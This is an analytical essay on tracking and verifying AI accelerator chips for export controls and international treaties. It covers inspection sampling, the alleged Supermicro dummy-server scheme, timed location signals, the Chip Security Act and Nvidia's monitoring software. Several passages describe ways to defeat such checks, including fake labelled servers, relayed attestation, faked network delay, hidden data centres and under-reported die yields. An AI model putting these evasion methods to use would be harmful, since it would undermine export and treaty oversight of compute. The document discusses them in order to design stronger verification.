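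According to the post, the machine contains a satellite positioning sensor, a gyroscope or both. When the sensor detects a move, the controls lock until the owner enters a code from the manufacturer. A gyroscope can detect that the machine has turned or tilted, but not where it has gone. The manufacturer can ask for the new location before providing the code, and an honest owner has a strong reason to answer because the machine is useless without the code.

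Export-controlled machine tools still reach Russia. *Putting the Pieces Together*, by the Washington research group C4ADS, describes shipments of five-axis machines, which can make aircraft parts, that an intermediary apparently sent to Russia in 2023. StateWatch, a Ukrainian organisation, writes that Japanese authorities have found about 30 lathes in Russia that were made by the Japanese company Tsugami. It also cites data that put Russian imports of Tsugami lathes and components at more than $62 million in 2024. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* reports that some were second-hand machines from China, and shows one built in 2001.

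These accounts don't show that the sensors fail, because none of them establishes that the diverted machines had any. A lathe from 2001 very likely didn't. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page on a Ukrainian government database of foreign equipment in Russian weapons production includes a call for manufacturers to use GPS trackers and remote shutdown, which suggests that many still don't. Judging the sensors would require finding out how many of the diverted machines had them and how the new owners got past the lock. The cases do show that a lock on new machines doesn't affect the second-hand trade in old ones.

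### A number on every missile

The United States and Russia tracked each other's nuclear missiles under the New START treaty, which entered into force in 2011. The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers including those not deployed, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and new missiles came under the treaty as soon as they left the factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left its plant.

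The identifiers let inspectors test the declarations. If Russia declared that a certain missile was at a certain base, and an inspector found a missile with a different identifier there, the inspector would know that the declaration was wrong even if the total was right. Identifiers on chips would likewise expose a data centre manager who borrowed 50 accelerators for the day of a count.

The system depended on both governments continuing to allow it. The War Zone reports that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Such a small excess is hard to confirm without inspections. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges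 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States hadn't replied to the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and that it said it would seek a new agreement instead.

### Which of these features chips share

| Goods | Number of items | Holders | Cost of tracking one item | Holder's reason to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exported computers | 390 in the first year | Banks, telephone companies and many others | An official's visit abroad | Weak, since the duties fell on the seller and Commerce |
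| Weapons in Ukraine | Not public, but worth $1.7 billion | Ukraine's armed forces | Reading a serial number, sometimes near the fighting | It wants further deliveries |
| Radioactive sources | About 17,800 reports a year | 977 companies and institutions that report | About seven minutes per report | It needs a licence to hold them |
| Machine tools that lock | Not public | Factories | A sensor, and a code after each move | The machine won't run otherwise |
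| Missiles and bombers | Up to 700 deployed on each side | Two governments | An identifier, notices and inspections | It wants the other side to report too |
| AI chips | About 1.2 million from Nvidia in one quarter | Probably thousands of companies | Minutes of paperwork, or a visit to a data centre | Weak, unless a law creates one |

AI chips share the features that made missiles and radioactive sources easier to track, since a few manufacturers make nearly all the chips and can number each one at the factory. Reporting shipments would be manageable despite the large number of chips. At the earlier estimate of 24,000 Nvidia consignments a year, one report each from the sender and receiver would make 48,000 reports. At the NRC's figure of seven minutes per report, these would take about 5,900 hours a year, or roughly three full-time jobs. Listing 200 serial numbers by hand would take longer,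 but the companies could export the list from their own records.

Chips are also easier to visit than the computers of 1998 were, because one data centre can hold 10,000 of them. An official who made 104 trips then saw 104 computers, or a few more where a buyer had several. The same number of trips to large data centres could cover a million chips if the official counted racks and checked a sample.

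The holder's reason to report is much harder to reproduce for chips. In most places, a company can own accelerators without a licence and sell them to a stranger without putting anyone in physical danger. A chip that locked after being moved, as the milling machines do, would give its owner a reason to report, but manufacturers have already sold millions without such a lock. A law could require a licence to hold more than a certain number of chips, much as the NRC requires one for radioactive sources. That would make the operator of a data centre in Texas or Johor careful about its records, but it would have little effect on a buyer in Shenzhen, who has no licence to lose.

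## Checking that recorded chips are where the records say

A data centre operator in Johor may keep careful records if it could lose its licence for failing to, but someone outside the company still has to check them. Reading a die identifier takes about five minutes, so inspectors will usually check a random sample of chips, and they need to know how likely that sample is to reveal a theft.

### How many chips to check

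Suppose the register lists N chips at a site and M of them are missing. The inspector picks n chips at random from the list and goes looking for them. The chance that all of them are there, so that the inspector finds nothing wrong, is:

(N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Each fraction represents one chip checked. The numerator and denominator both fall by one from each fraction to the next because the inspector doesn't check the same chip twice. If the sample is a small part of the list, the result is close to (1 − M/N)ⁿ.

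If 500 of 10,000 recorded chips are missing, each chip an inspector picks at random has about a 95% chance of being present. The chance that 59 picks are all present is about 4.8%, so 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If only 50 are missing, the inspector needs about 580 checks for the same chance.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at five minutes each |
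|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 50 | 581 | 48 hours |
| 17 | 1,615 | 135 hours |
| 1 | 9,500 | 792 hours |

An inspector who finds all 59 chips in a random sample has good evidence against a loss of 500, but would have had only a 26% chance of noticing a loss of 50. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring for as few as 17 H100s, so enforcing it by random sampling would take a much larger sample.

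The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends mostly on the share missing, not on the size of the site. If 5,000 chips are missing from a site with 100,000, 59 checks are still enough. But a theft of 500 chips is harder to detect at the larger site, where the inspector would need about 600 checks.

To find missing chips, the inspector has to pick serial numbers from the register and look for those chips, because a sample taken from the floor includes only chips that are present. Picking some machines from the floor and looking them up in the register can also reveal chips that nobody registered. The operator shouldn't learn which numbers the inspector has picked until the check begins.

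### When whole racks are missing

Suppose the site had 139 full racks of 72 accelerators each, or 10,008 in total, and the operator sold seven racks. If their places are empty, the inspector can count the remaining 132 racks in a few minutes and doesn't need a sample. Sampling matters when the operator has filled the gaps with things that look like racks.

The inspector has to pick 48 of the 139 racks at random to have a 95% chance of including a fake one. Checking one chip in each is enough, because every chip in a fake rack is fake. That is slightly fewer checks than the 59 needed when sampling single chips, but the inspector has to visit more than a third of the racks. If only one rack is fake, the inspector has to visit 133 for the same chance of including it.

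Chips in the same rack tend to be present or missing together, so a second check in a rack adds little to the first. Checking 60 chips, 12 in each of five racks, would save time, but the chance of picking at least one of the seven fake racks would be only 23%.

If a thief instead took three or four chips from every rack, checking all 72 chips in any one rack would expose the theft. The inspector usually won't know which kind of theft to expect, so picking individual chips at random from the whole list is safer. Fifty-nine checks then give about the same chance of detecting either kind of theft.

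### Four ways to look for a chip

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to check a chip's location that BIS could put in place in about a year. They treat fixed cameras and guided video tours as separate methods, but the two have similar weaknesses.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Main blind spot | Their rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Travel and staff time for every visit | Entry to the data halls | Fake machines, and sites that nobody declared | High |
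| Remote video | Cameras or staff time, but no travel | Cameras inside, or staff to carry one | Fake footage as well as fake machines | Medium |
| Short-notice return | Couriers, spare chips and secure storage | Staff must take chips out of servers | Relabelled chips | High |
| Timed network signals | Under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | A network connection to the chip | Chips that are boxed or switched off | High |

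Before a site visit, the operator sends the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the delivery records and the names of the staff who will show them around. The inspectors look for a random sample of the serial numbers, photograph what they find and report any differences. Avellar and Grunewald consider visits too expensive for routine use and would keep them for high-risk exports.

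Inspectors can only check places they know about. Avellar and Grunewald cite Iraq, where inspections focused on particular facilities and the IAEA missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Similarly, inspectors could find every recorded chip in Johor and learn nothing about an unrecorded site nearby.

### The dummy servers in the Supermicro case

An American court case involves an alleged attempt to defeat an inspection. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that prosecutors charged three men in March with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, formerly a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor.

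Prosecutors say servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and then on to customers in China. According to the indictment, the group falsified records and prepared dummy servers to fool auditors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the dummies as non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, that stood in for servers already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

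Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea. Sun's plea doesn't prove the case against the other two. Supermicro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme.

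If the allegations are right, a larger sample would not have helped. The formula assumes that an inspector who looks for a missing chip will notice that it's missing. An inspector who recognises only half the fakes needs about twice as many checks, and one who trusts the label could check all 10,000 without finding a problem.

An empty case can carry a real label, so inspectors have to test the identity of a working chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and then confirming the result with attestation on a powered-on chip. In attestation, the chip signs a random number from the inspector, which an empty case can't do.

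The inspector should also disconnect the server from outside networks before running the test. Otherwise, a computer inside the dummy could pass the random number to the real server in China and return its signature.

### Video tours and chips sent by courier

In a remote inspection, the auditor watches live video from fixed cameras or from a camera that a staff member carries where the auditor directs. The auditor can ask staff to show a particular rack, open a server or hold up a code chosen a moment earlier. These unplanned requests make it harder to pass off a recording as live video. Avellar and Grunewald worry, however, that software could generate a convincing fake of the whole scene in real time.

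One proposal is to use cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key, each placed in view of another. That would protect the footage but wouldn't identify the chips, because a dummy server looks the same as a real one on genuine video. The auditor would still need a signature from the chip itself. Screenshots of the operator's inventory software are no substitute for that signature, because the operator controls the software.

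In a short-notice return, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office, preferably by an established courier. Officials would identify the chips and send them back, and BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

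The deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from a buyer in China, who has no reason to return it. A smuggler who still controls the chip could meet the deadline more easily, since a courier could fly it from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. Embassy staff would also have to power up the chip and check its signature, because a smuggler could send a different chip with a forged label.

Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add little to the chip replacements that data centres already make, which is true if BIS spreads its requests over a whole country. At a single site with 10,000 accelerators, however, about 45 chips a year need replacing, so requesting 59 would more than double the work. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the accelerators come four to a tray, so returning one would probably mean sending the other three too.

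### How far a signal can travel

The fourth method times an attestation check. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the border. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most:

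300 × 2 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres away

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 17.3 milliseconds on any network. The chip replied sooner than that, so it can't be in Shenzhen. It is probably less than 200 kilometres from Singapore, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

A reply after 30 milliseconds is much less useful, because the limit is then 4,500 kilometres, which includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The chip may be in China, or it may be in Johor on a slow connection. Every millisecond that the chip takes to sign the number also adds 150 kilometres to the limit.

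Ordinary networks can add a lot of delay. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a September 2024 test from British Columbia in which Amazon's cloud answered several times faster than Microsoft's. The distance calculated from Microsoft's delay was long enough to reach across the Pacific.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, but as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues, this only enlarges the area where the chip could be. If a chip that normally answers in 2 milliseconds starts taking 30, officials have a reason to ask why. More landmarks help because the chip must be within the distance limit for every one. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

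Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use private fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is. This could fool inspectors who calculate the chip's maximum distance from normal internet speeds, but not those who calculate it from the speed of light. If inspectors assume that signals travel 100 kilometres per millisecond, they will conclude that a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply is within 1,500 kilometres. Over direct private fibre, it could be 3,000 kilometres away, far enough to be in Shenzhen. Inspectors who want proof should use the speed-of-light limit and put landmarks close to the chips.

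The method also fails if someone copies the chip's key or takes over a landmark server and fakes its measurements. Tee and Happel proposed fingerprints because of the risk that keys could be copied.

Even without cheating, the location is approximate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that it is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data centre in Johor from its neighbour.

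### Chips that don't answer

A chip in a crate or storeroom can't reply to a location check without power and a network connection, so a missing reply doesn't show whether the chip has been stolen or is waiting for repair.

Officials can also learn from a missing reply, but only if the register shows which chips should have replied. They could require every installed chip to reply once a month, and owners to report any chip they take out of service. A smuggled chip would then reply slowly or not at all, and its owner would have to explain why.

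GIGABYTE said it shipped servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The servers reportedly turned up in Shanghai. If the customer had needed to show a monthly reply from each chip, officials might have noticed a problem within weeks of the chips leaving.

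### Combining signals with visits

In 2026 CSET compared timed signals with physical inspections, the two methods it considered best for checking a chip's location. It found signals more cost-effective and concluded that a signal system with a few inspections would probably work best.

The sampling formula helps explain why. Suppose officials send signals to all 10,000 chips at a site, and 9,700 answer quickly enough to prove they are nearby. If smugglers have taken 50, the missing chips should be among the other 300. A visiting inspector would need only 16 random checks within that group for a 95% chance of finding one missing, instead of about 580 across the whole site. This smaller sample is enough only if the signals are genuine, so the inspector should also test a few chips that answered.

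Using signals to check location looks cheap even on the higher estimates. IAPS says that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same study for the figures in their table, but these are much higher once the yearly cost of the landmarks is included. Even so, $12.5 million comes to around $2.60 per chip if Nvidia ships about 4.8 million chips a year, as the estimate for one quarter suggests.

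These figures leave out the work of keeping the register, following up slow or missing replies, and visiting sites when the explanations aren't good enough. If 1% of 4.8 million chips failed to respond in a month, BIS would need the staff to deal with 48,000 cases, though many would belong to the same few owners.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act may soon require exporters to use some of these checks. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Senate version would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export. These might include regular location checks through a server, software that authenticates the chip, or export certificates. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

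The House version calls for location checks that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says chipmakers could choose the method and on-site inspections might qualify. It also says companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a chip changes location or turns up somewhere other than the place listed on its licence application.

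Another supporter, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes a narrower duty, in which companies keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Commerce Department could build up a register of chips if companies reported every move under the Act, but with reports of suspicious moves alone, it would receive warnings about particular chips without knowing how many are in each country.

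The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November, the Trump administration had discussed it and the two other chip measures in the Senate's defence bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final defence package. The journalist Eastland reported that this was the last approval the measures needed. People familiar with the talks said the text had changed little and expected Congress to publish it within days. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

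Eastland describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. Inventory monitoring could be much weaker than location tracking if the Commerce Department accepts a list kept by the operator. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved falsified records, so the rules would need to specify how an independent party checks an operator's records.

### Nvidia's software and the dispute over tracking

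The chip industry's main objection, which Nvidia and other companies made through the Semiconductor Industry Association, was that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. But in November 2026 Newsroom America reported that Nvidia had privately told a lawmaker that tracking was feasible. AI Frontiers had earlier reported that Nvidia had acknowledged that a system could send limited data about a chip's location and configuration.

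Nvidia had also been building such a system. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional program, then unreleased, that would estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia now calls its monitoring software Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the software.

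According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs the software, an open-source program, on its servers. It reads data about the GPUs without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The software works with chips of the H100's generation, but it uses attestation to check a chip's identity only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

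Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked that number, and it equals only about a twelfth of the chips Nvidia is estimated to have shipped in a single quarter. Still, if the number is roughly right, the objection that tracking is untested has become much weaker. The harder test will be customers who want to fool the software, since the companies that installed it voluntarily probably had little to hide.

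The new requirement may also miss the companies most likely to smuggle. It applies to neoclouds, while many known diversions involve distributors, resellers and shell companies. Nvidia hasn't given a start date or a list of covered chips. It also hasn't disclosed a penalty for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

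It's also unclear how much Nvidia will see. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a TechCrunch report that the software doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. That is hard to reconcile with TecnoAndroid's description of a service run by Nvidia, unless customers control what Nvidia can see. Nvidia says the software lets customers prove where their chips are when BIS audits them. If customers decide when to share that proof, a smuggler can withhold it.

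Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites. It knows its own machines better than any government inspector, but it also wants to keep selling to the companies it inspects. Its new chief compliance officer will report to both the board and Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive on 23 November. Korea JoongAng Daily reports doubts about how independent the new compliance and security executives will be. Independent auditors could avoid Nvidia's conflict of interest, provided the companies they inspect can't replace them after a bad report.

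China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as back doors into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. The Heritage Foundation argues that a timed signal can confirm a chip's location without sending any other information. This is a good answer for a signal that does nothing else, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data about the condition of each GPU.

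Part of China's concern is what location checks could lead to. The IAPS paper on location checks suggests that, once chips have other built-in controls, regulators could remotely lock those that are misbehaving or in restricted places. Remote locking would need more than a timed signal, but a foreign owner may not trust the American government to stop at checking location. Publishing the server's program would only partly reassure the owner, who would also need to know what the chip's firmware can do.

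## Using shipment counts to verify an agreement between states

China's suspicion of American location checks would matter more under a treaty, because each side would have to let the other check its chips. Under export controls, the United States can attach conditions to a sale, and a foreign data centre that wants the chips has to accept them. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, neither would depend on the other's permission in this way. Each would keep its own records and suspect the other of hiding hardware. A chip that Huawei makes in China and sells to a data centre there never crosses a border, so no foreign exporter or customs service has a record of it.

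A state that broke a treaty would also be a stronger opponent than a smuggler, because it could order its own customs service, power companies and data centres to help hide the chips. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks. They want the checks to make cheating much harder, for example by making a banned training run take over 100 times as long.

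### What the proposals ask states to declare

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the party that has to show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. In a treaty between the United States and China, each would be both. Organisations would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for, where "large" means thousands of high-end chips. The Verifier then has to establish four things:

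- The declared work took place as described.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no undeclared clusters.

Chip accounting helps mainly to find undeclared clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this by following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with an exemption for small users. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, so an excellent chip count wouldn't make up for poor checks on what the known chips are doing.

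Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had only a 30% chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, the chance that at least one caught it would be:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

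The real figure would probably be lower, because the layers aren't fully independent. A government that can keep its staff quiet weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They don't think states could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but expect they could after five years of serious effort. States would install simple checking devices in data centres and build one data centre that both sides trust, where they could run tests without exposing secrets. Like Scher and Thiergart, they consider that developers might spread a training run over many sites, so the checks have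 to include small data centres.

The other three proposals start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart would have countries report which data centres house AI chips and how many chips each holds. Inspectors would look for a random sample of those chips, and cameras and guarded perimeters would stop chips leaving between visits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require chipmakers to register their factories and report their output and sales. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers and buyers' records.

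Belfield would make his registry and random audits the first phases of a Secure Chips Agreement. The registry could start with reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, the best chips would need built-in security features, and members would withhold those chips from states that don't accept international safeguards on AI.

| Proposal | What is declared | Who checks | How long it would take |
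|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Data centres with AI chips, and the number of chips in each | International inspectors | Inspections are technically possible now; secure location checks built into chips need at least two years |
| Harack and colleagues | What data centres compute | The states themselves, with equipment both sides trust | A few years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Ownership and use of large clusters | A government or a third party | No overall date; whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but the technical layers need much more research |
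| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip output and sales, then each chip's holder, location and purpose | An international body, national regulators and outside auditors | No date, though they want work to start now |
| Belfield | Transfers and ownership of the best chips | Auditors who visit factories, suppliers and data centres at random | Years or decades |

The estimates differ partly because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already want an agreement and ask how soon inspectors could start work, while Belfield includes the time it takes to build the institutions. Belfield points out that the international system for nuclear energy took decades to develop.

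### The balance of unaccounted chips

A treaty body could use the same kind of equation as a uranium plant:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared in monitored sites − chips proved destroyed

No state has made such a declaration, but public estimates give an idea of the numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's figures of 20.2 million chips made worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They give the unit as chips, but it is probably H100-equivalents, which Epoch usually uses for world totals. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million untraced.

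Each term needs a range. For chips made, it is reasonable to assume 10% either way, because Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's A100 output in one early quarter was uncertain by about 25% and some of the errors should cancel over many quarters. Declarations might cover 15.7 million chips if only the known owners took part, or 19.2 million if investigators traced all but a million chips. Both figures assume that known owners declare everything.

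Failures on the Delta supercomputer suggest that between 0.2% and 1% of chips need replacing each year. If the average chip is about a year old, that puts the number destroyed at between 40,000 and 200,000. But few owners will have kept proof that they destroyed a dead chip, so the low estimate for chips proven destroyed is zero.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
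| Made | 18.2 | 20.2 | 22.2 |
| Declared in monitored sites | 15.7 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Proved destroyed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unaccounted for | −1.2 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

The lowest remainder comes from using the low figure for production and the high figures for the other two terms, and the highest comes from using the high figure for production and the low figures for the others. A negative remainder would mean that owners had declared more chips than the production estimate allowed, so the estimate was too low.

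The three errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, the uranium operator's method of taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined error of 2.7 million chips. With an estimate of 2.6 million unaccounted chips, the actual number could be anywhere from zero to about 5.3 million.

The estimate of production contributes the most uncertainty but is the easiest to improve, because manufacturers know what they made. With exact production figures, the range would narrow to between about 0.9 and 4.4 million. The parties would also have to agree on a closing date for the count. The five largest suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or nearly 350,000 a week, so a one-week disagreement about the date could change the count by more than three clusters of 100,000.

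### How small a cluster the count can rule out

Whether a remainder of 2.6 million is acceptable depends on the size of cluster the treaty is meant to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposals, including plans by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre. Those two plans state their thresholds in operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so a limit of 10¹⁷ is equivalent to about 100 H100s.

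| Proposal | What applies above the threshold | Threshold in H100s | Share of the 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Monitoring | 16 | 0.00008% |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licensing | 100 | 0.0005% |
| Aguirre | Licensing | 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Aguirre | Ban | 100,000 | 0.5% |

The middle estimate would be enough for 26 clusters of 100,000. Ruling out even one of them by subtraction would require a total error below half a percent, about the shortage that grain traders tolerate. That seems achievable with factory records and good inspections. Ruling out a cluster just above MIRI's threshold would require an error below one in a million, which isn't realistic for chips that owners have bought, sold and scrapped for years without a register.

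Unaccounted-for chips could be spread over thousands of laboratories and storerooms, and many could be broken. Koopmanschap and Barten treat their figure of one million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of its size. By their figures, a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, so a state that put them all in one building would have trouble hiding it. Verification therefore needs a physical search as well as a count.

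### Chips made before the declarations begin

Chips that owners bought before the treaty would probably make up most of the remainder at first. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would require owners to report these chips and have the reports checked against the past few years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect records of university purchases to be easy to get. Inspectors would have to find any chips missing from the records.

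Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s. It draws about 10 megawatts but needs only a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, where a row of large cooling towers looks odd. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found on supermarkets and hotels, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container.

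The paper cites a test of a computer program that searched satellite images for data centres. The program found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The paper cautions that its 10,000-chip figure relies on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The state could use a site that already needs a lot of electricity, and Scher and colleagues mention sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. A state might also put a data centre underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) set out to study how easily others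 could detect one, because nobody had seriously investigated the question.

The hidden stock can't grow if the treaty body tracks every new chip, which is the best reply to this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten say the search for hidden chips would then be necessary only once, when a state joins. But the hidden stock would shrink only slowly. At the Delta replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 each year, and better algorithms could make the rest more useful.

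### Factories outside the count

A treaty with China couldn't start from the six companies in Belfield's initial registry, because none of them is Chinese and the registry would miss Huawei's chips. Belfield designed it for the United States and its allies, and wrote in 2024 that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. Huawei shipped the equivalent of about 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025. That was only 3% of what the five largest suppliers shipped, but a year at that rate would be enough for five clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

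A secret chip factory is a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be so large and complex. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, and only three companies make the fast memory that accelerators need. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking this equipment could prevent secret production for years. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also track some smaller items, such as special gases and the masks that carry the circuit pattern.

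But the factories that make Huawei's chips aren't secret. Chinese factories have made advanced chips on older machines, so tracking EUV equipment wouldn't reveal how many they produce, and inspectors would need to go inside. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory the treaty body can't track, so the Chinese government would have to either admit inspectors or close some of its most important factories.

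Even with access, inspectors would have trouble verifying how many dies fail testing. Suppose a factory makes a million accelerator dies and reports that 50% failed, when only 40% did. It has 100,000 good dies that aren't in the account, and Cankaya's committed list wouldn't reveal them. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the tests, or collect the failed dies and see them destroyed.

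### When the declaration is false

A state could also declare 100,000 chips at a site that has only 60,000 and fill the gaps with dummies, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. Random sampling would expose such a large shortfall quickly if inspectors could test the chips. But testing them by attestation relies on the manufacturer's certificates, so American inspectors in Shenzhen would have to trust Huawei, and Chinese inspectors in Texas would have to trust Nvidia.

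Baker and colleagues regard this as one of several severe problems with security features inside chips. If the features turned out to be flawed, states might have to replace the hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart describe a cheaper approach, in which both sides agree on a small separate processor and fit it next to each existing chip inside a tamper-proof case. They estimate one to two years for development and another year for production and fitting, though someone would have to find the chips before fitting the processors.

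People inside the programme may be the best source of evidence that a declaration is false, since a large cluster needs builders, technicians and researchers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the value of whistleblowers is unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers would also be less useful for small sites, which need fewer staff.

Nuclear inspectors have caught false declarations before. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the discrepancies that the IAEA found in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. But this didn't stop North Korea's programme. The country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons.

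### Iraq's undeclared sites

A declaration can also be accurate about every site it lists but omit the most important one. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material, including reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and Iraq was building a secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme within months.

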